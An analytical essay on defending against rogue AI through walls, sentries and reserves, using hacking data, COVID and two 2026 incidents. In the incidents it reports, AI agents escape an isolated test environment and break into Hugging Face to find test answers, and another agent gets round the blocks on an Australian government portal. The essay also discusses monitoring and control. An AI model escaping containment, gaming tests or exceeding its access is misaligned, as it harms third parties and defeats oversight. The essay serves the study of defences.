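A firm with 69 open flaws may still avoid serious harm if somebody notices the intruder and removes it in time. Defences against a rogue AI can therefore work like sentries or reserves as well as walls. Walls resist every attacker, whether or not anyone knows an attack is under way. Sentries raise the alarm but stop nobody. Reserves are people, factories and computers that somebody can direct to wherever the trouble is. The evidence on how well they work comes from ordinary hacking, a pandemic, and two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

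### Walls

Software with fewer flaws is the most familiar wall. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. Programmers fixed it before release.

Few software projects have Google's resources. About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP, which one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintain, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In August 2026 researchers working partly with AI tools developed a way to take over web servers by exploiting PHP. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Israeli officers made a similar mistake when they judged Hamas's plan too difficult to carry out.

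In biology, the main wall is the screening of DNA orders. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would probably order pieces of DNA from a supplier. Most large suppliers check both the customer and the sequence, but these checks are largely voluntary, and some sellers don't do them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that toxins redesigned with AI could get past the screening software, which caught most of them after an update. Screening does not cover DNA that a laboratory makes on its own machine.

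AI companies also guard their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's monitoring. Companies restrict which employees can access the weights, and since 2025 Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave its servers, so that copying a large model would take a long time. These protections don't apply to models that developers publish for anyone to download.

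Isolation means keeping a machine off outside networks. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in what it called a highly isolated environment, whose only outside link was a server for installing software. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, found an unknown flaw in that server and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Power and water companies also try to isolate their control systems, but many keep a connection for maintenance.

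### Sentries

Companies watch their networks for intruders, with mixed results. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025 the victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent the year before, and in the rest they learned of the intrusion from someone else. Routers and similar devices often cannot run monitoring software, and spies who hid one program on them stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, companies that kept their records for only 90 days, as many do, could no longer tell how the spies had got in.

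One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before the public announcement, according to Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

To detect disease, many countries test sewage and hospital samples, mostly for known germs. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen, but few places do this routinely. A disease that spreads without obvious symptoms is the hardest to detect. HIV had been spreading for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

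### Reserves

Mandiant's 500,000 hours are about a year of full-time work for 280 people. Other firms and government agencies have similar teams, but all of them together could not help many thousands of victims at once.

Rapid patching (installing software repairs quickly) is a reserve that reaches far more victims, because the same repair works for everybody. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that deadlines had averaged two to three weeks and that agencies got 180 days to adjust. At one agency only 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day rule, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Concentrating on the most dangerous flaws is economy of force, and it may be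 the only way to make three days possible. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage even that.

Backup copies let a victim rebuild after an attack. Criminals now target the backups first, and Kutscher describes gangs deleting them so that the victim must pay or start again. A company can protect its backups by storing them on a separate system in a form that nobody can alter, which amounts to building a wall round the reserve.

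The reserve against a new disease consists of vaccines, drugs and the factories to make them. Manufacturers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of receiving a virus's genetic sequence, but trials and mass production take much longer. In 2025 the American health department shrank this reserve by cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

Cloud companies can suspend a customer within minutes, and the owner of a data centre can switch it off. Either step works only if they know where the AI is running. If it had copied itself to hacked computers in several countries, the police in each one would have to act.

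Trusted AI systems could be the fastest reserve, because copies of a model can start on a new task almost at once. After the July break-in, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that lets selected organisations use its models for defence.

### Barak's case for the alarm

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that an alarm, not a lock, keeps burglars out of a house. Much safety work trains models to refuse harmful requests, but someone determined to build a weapon will keep trying after a refusal and needs only one answer. If the company also watches for suspicious requests, that person has to escape notice every time.

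If a model refuses 99 in 100 harmful requests, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor notices only 5 in 100 such requests, the attacker has about a 0.6 per cent chance of making all 100 attempts unnoticed, even though the monitor is far less reliable than the refusals. Barak adds that a company can set its monitor to flag requests on slight suspicion, because a false alarm takes up only an investigator's time, while a mistaken refusal turns away an honest biologist.

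The monitor's advantage comes from repeated requests. An attacker who needs only two would escape it nine times in ten, and a careful rogue AI would try to act rarely. Barak acknowledges that monitoring may take more computing power than the work it monitors, and that governments could use the same tools to spy on their citizens.

Barak also claims that the harm a hostile system can do depends on its relative power. With its more than 50 nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because others are stronger. He thinks the world can likewise survive some hostile AI systems, even very intelligent ones, if the computing power serving defenders stays well ahead of the computing power serving attackers. He wants a fixed, high share of computing always devoted to safety.

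This argument compares total strength, but an attacker doesn't have to face all the defenders at once. In 1940 the Allies had more divisions than Germany and were still heavily outnumbered at Sedan. Barak's balance protects people only if the friendly systems can reach the attacked place, with permission to act, before the damage is done. He partly answers this by predicting that the stronger, friendly systems would discover dangerous technologies first, giving everyone time to prepare. But the PHP team had two years to prepare, and its problem was that nobody thought the work was urgent.

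Barak also cites Pearl Harbor and the 2023 Hamas attack as cases where more intelligence could have helped the defender, though both defenders already had a good deal of evidence and used it poorly.

### Measured times

An alarm is useful only if the response is quicker than the attack. Defenders have measured both for several kinds of threat.

| Threat | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that attackers exploited, 2025 | Began on average 7 days before a repair existed | Median of 43 days to finish repairing |
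| PHP flaws, October 2026 | First known attempt 4 days before the repair | Emergency firewall rules 9 hours before the announcement |
| Intrusions into networks, 2025 | Passed access to a second gang in a median of 22 seconds | Median of 14 days to discover |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic declared 60 days after the virus's sequence came out | First vaccine authorised after a large trial at 326 days |
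| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 11 to 13 July | Breach announced 16 July, source found 20 July |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | About an hour on 19 June | Found by 12 August, reported 10 September, portal closed 15 September |

The first row shows the biggest change. In 2018 attackers started exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was a day before the patch, and in 2025 it was a week before. These averages exaggerate the danger of a typical flaw because they cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

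Repairs also became slower. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the exploited flaws listed by CISA, down from 38 per cent. The median repair took 43 days, up from 32, and IT Brew's *By the numbers* notes that the typical organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Verizon blames AI for shrinking the time available for repairs from months to hours. Its figures are weak evidence for that because, as CPO Magazine (2026) points out, they end in October 2025, before the advances of 2026. Mandiant's investigators concluded that most break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

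The PHP case shows how a fast reserve works. The repair came out on the afternoon of 21 October. Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, counted tens of thousands of attempts to use the flaws within 45 minutes, and soon afterwards millions. But it had already added firewall rules that blocked them. It could do this for every customer at once without asking, because they had signed up for that protection. Some operators took their sites offline, including 32 British government services and the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site.

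CISA gave American agencies until 29 October, eight days after the repair, to deal with the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The PHP Foundation said in the first days that it knew of no successful attack, and when CISA issued its order, the extent of the exploitation was still unclear. The danger remained because 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supports.

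In a pandemic the reserve is much slower. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died of COVID-19 in the official counts. Russia and China had approved vaccines earlier, without waiting for large trials. In 2021 the G7 governments adopted a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, but nobody has met it yet for a new disease.

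### Two breaches in 2026

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, and from press accounts. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI took four more days to work out that the agents it was running were responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

The Medicare breach took much longer to surface. An OpenAI agent that its developers had asked to research public spending on medicine got round the blocks on an Australian government statistics portal and read some non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions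 of past runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australians, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, the day they confirmed the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, and 83 of them passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The government had a security centre working round the clock, but it had not noticed the breach and so could not respond.

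### Law, speed and trust

Defenders have to obey the law, so they usually need the owner's consent or the police to clean up a hacked network, and getting either takes time. Even inside one organisation, a reserve that must wait for a decision can arrive too late, as happened in Normandy with the panzer divisions that only Hitler could release. Governments and companies can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance, as Cloudflare's customers had done. CISA's three-day rule does something similar. Agreeing in advance is harder for drastic steps. A standing order to cut off a data centre would itself be dangerous, because hospitals and banks may be using the same machines.

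Some attacks would be over before any reserve could respond. In Mandiant's cases, one gang hands access to another within 22 seconds because it installs the second gang's software as it breaks in. A biological attack would be slower but harder to stop. If infections double every five days, they grow about a millionfold in 100 days, so a vaccine that met the G7's 100-day target would still arrive very late unless people stayed apart or wore masks in the meantime. Changes in people's behaviour did slow the virus in 2020. Stocks of good masks are therefore a reserve too, and they need no research.

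The fastest reserves may also be the least trustworthy. According to Richter, the researchers who discovered the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. The best defender and the likely attacker can therefore be the same system. If all defenders relied on one model, a hidden fault in it would disable them all. Some researchers propose having an older, weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, check a stronger one and pass suspicious cases to humans. The check becomes less reliable as the gap between the two models grows.

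### Walls with nothing behind them

| Domain | Walls | Reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run networks | Hardened, closely watched software | Firewall rules within hours, response teams within days |
| Small organisations | Old software, often unrepaired | Few, and the alarm may come from an outsider weeks later |
| Disease | Voluntary screening of DNA orders | Masks and distancing at once, vaccines after months |
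| Model weights | Restricted access, slow copying | Almost none once a copy is out |
| Power and water | Partly isolated control systems | Manual operation, but large transformers take a year or more to replace |

Model weights are the clearest case of a wall without a reserve. A company cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can a stolen password, so somebody would have to find and shut down every machine running it. Power grids come next, because nobody keeps many spare large transformers. Defences against disease do include reserves, but they are slow and the losses are permanent.

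The commitments that companies made in 2026 mostly add walls and sentries. After the July break-in OpenAI promised strict controls on its hacking tests, and in October it was reportedly moving the training of its most advanced models offline. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, which the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI took until August to notice what its agent had done in June. But the accord gives nobody new teams, factories or powers to use in an emergency.

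OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, published on 16 September, could shorten response times more directly. Under it, OpenAI promises public reports within six business days for cases that are ready, and within 12 for those that need a little investigation. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication makes sense because a public report could lead other attackers to a hole that the victim hasn't yet closed, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim privately. A fixed deadline for that private warning would have saved Australia's government weeks in 2026. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.
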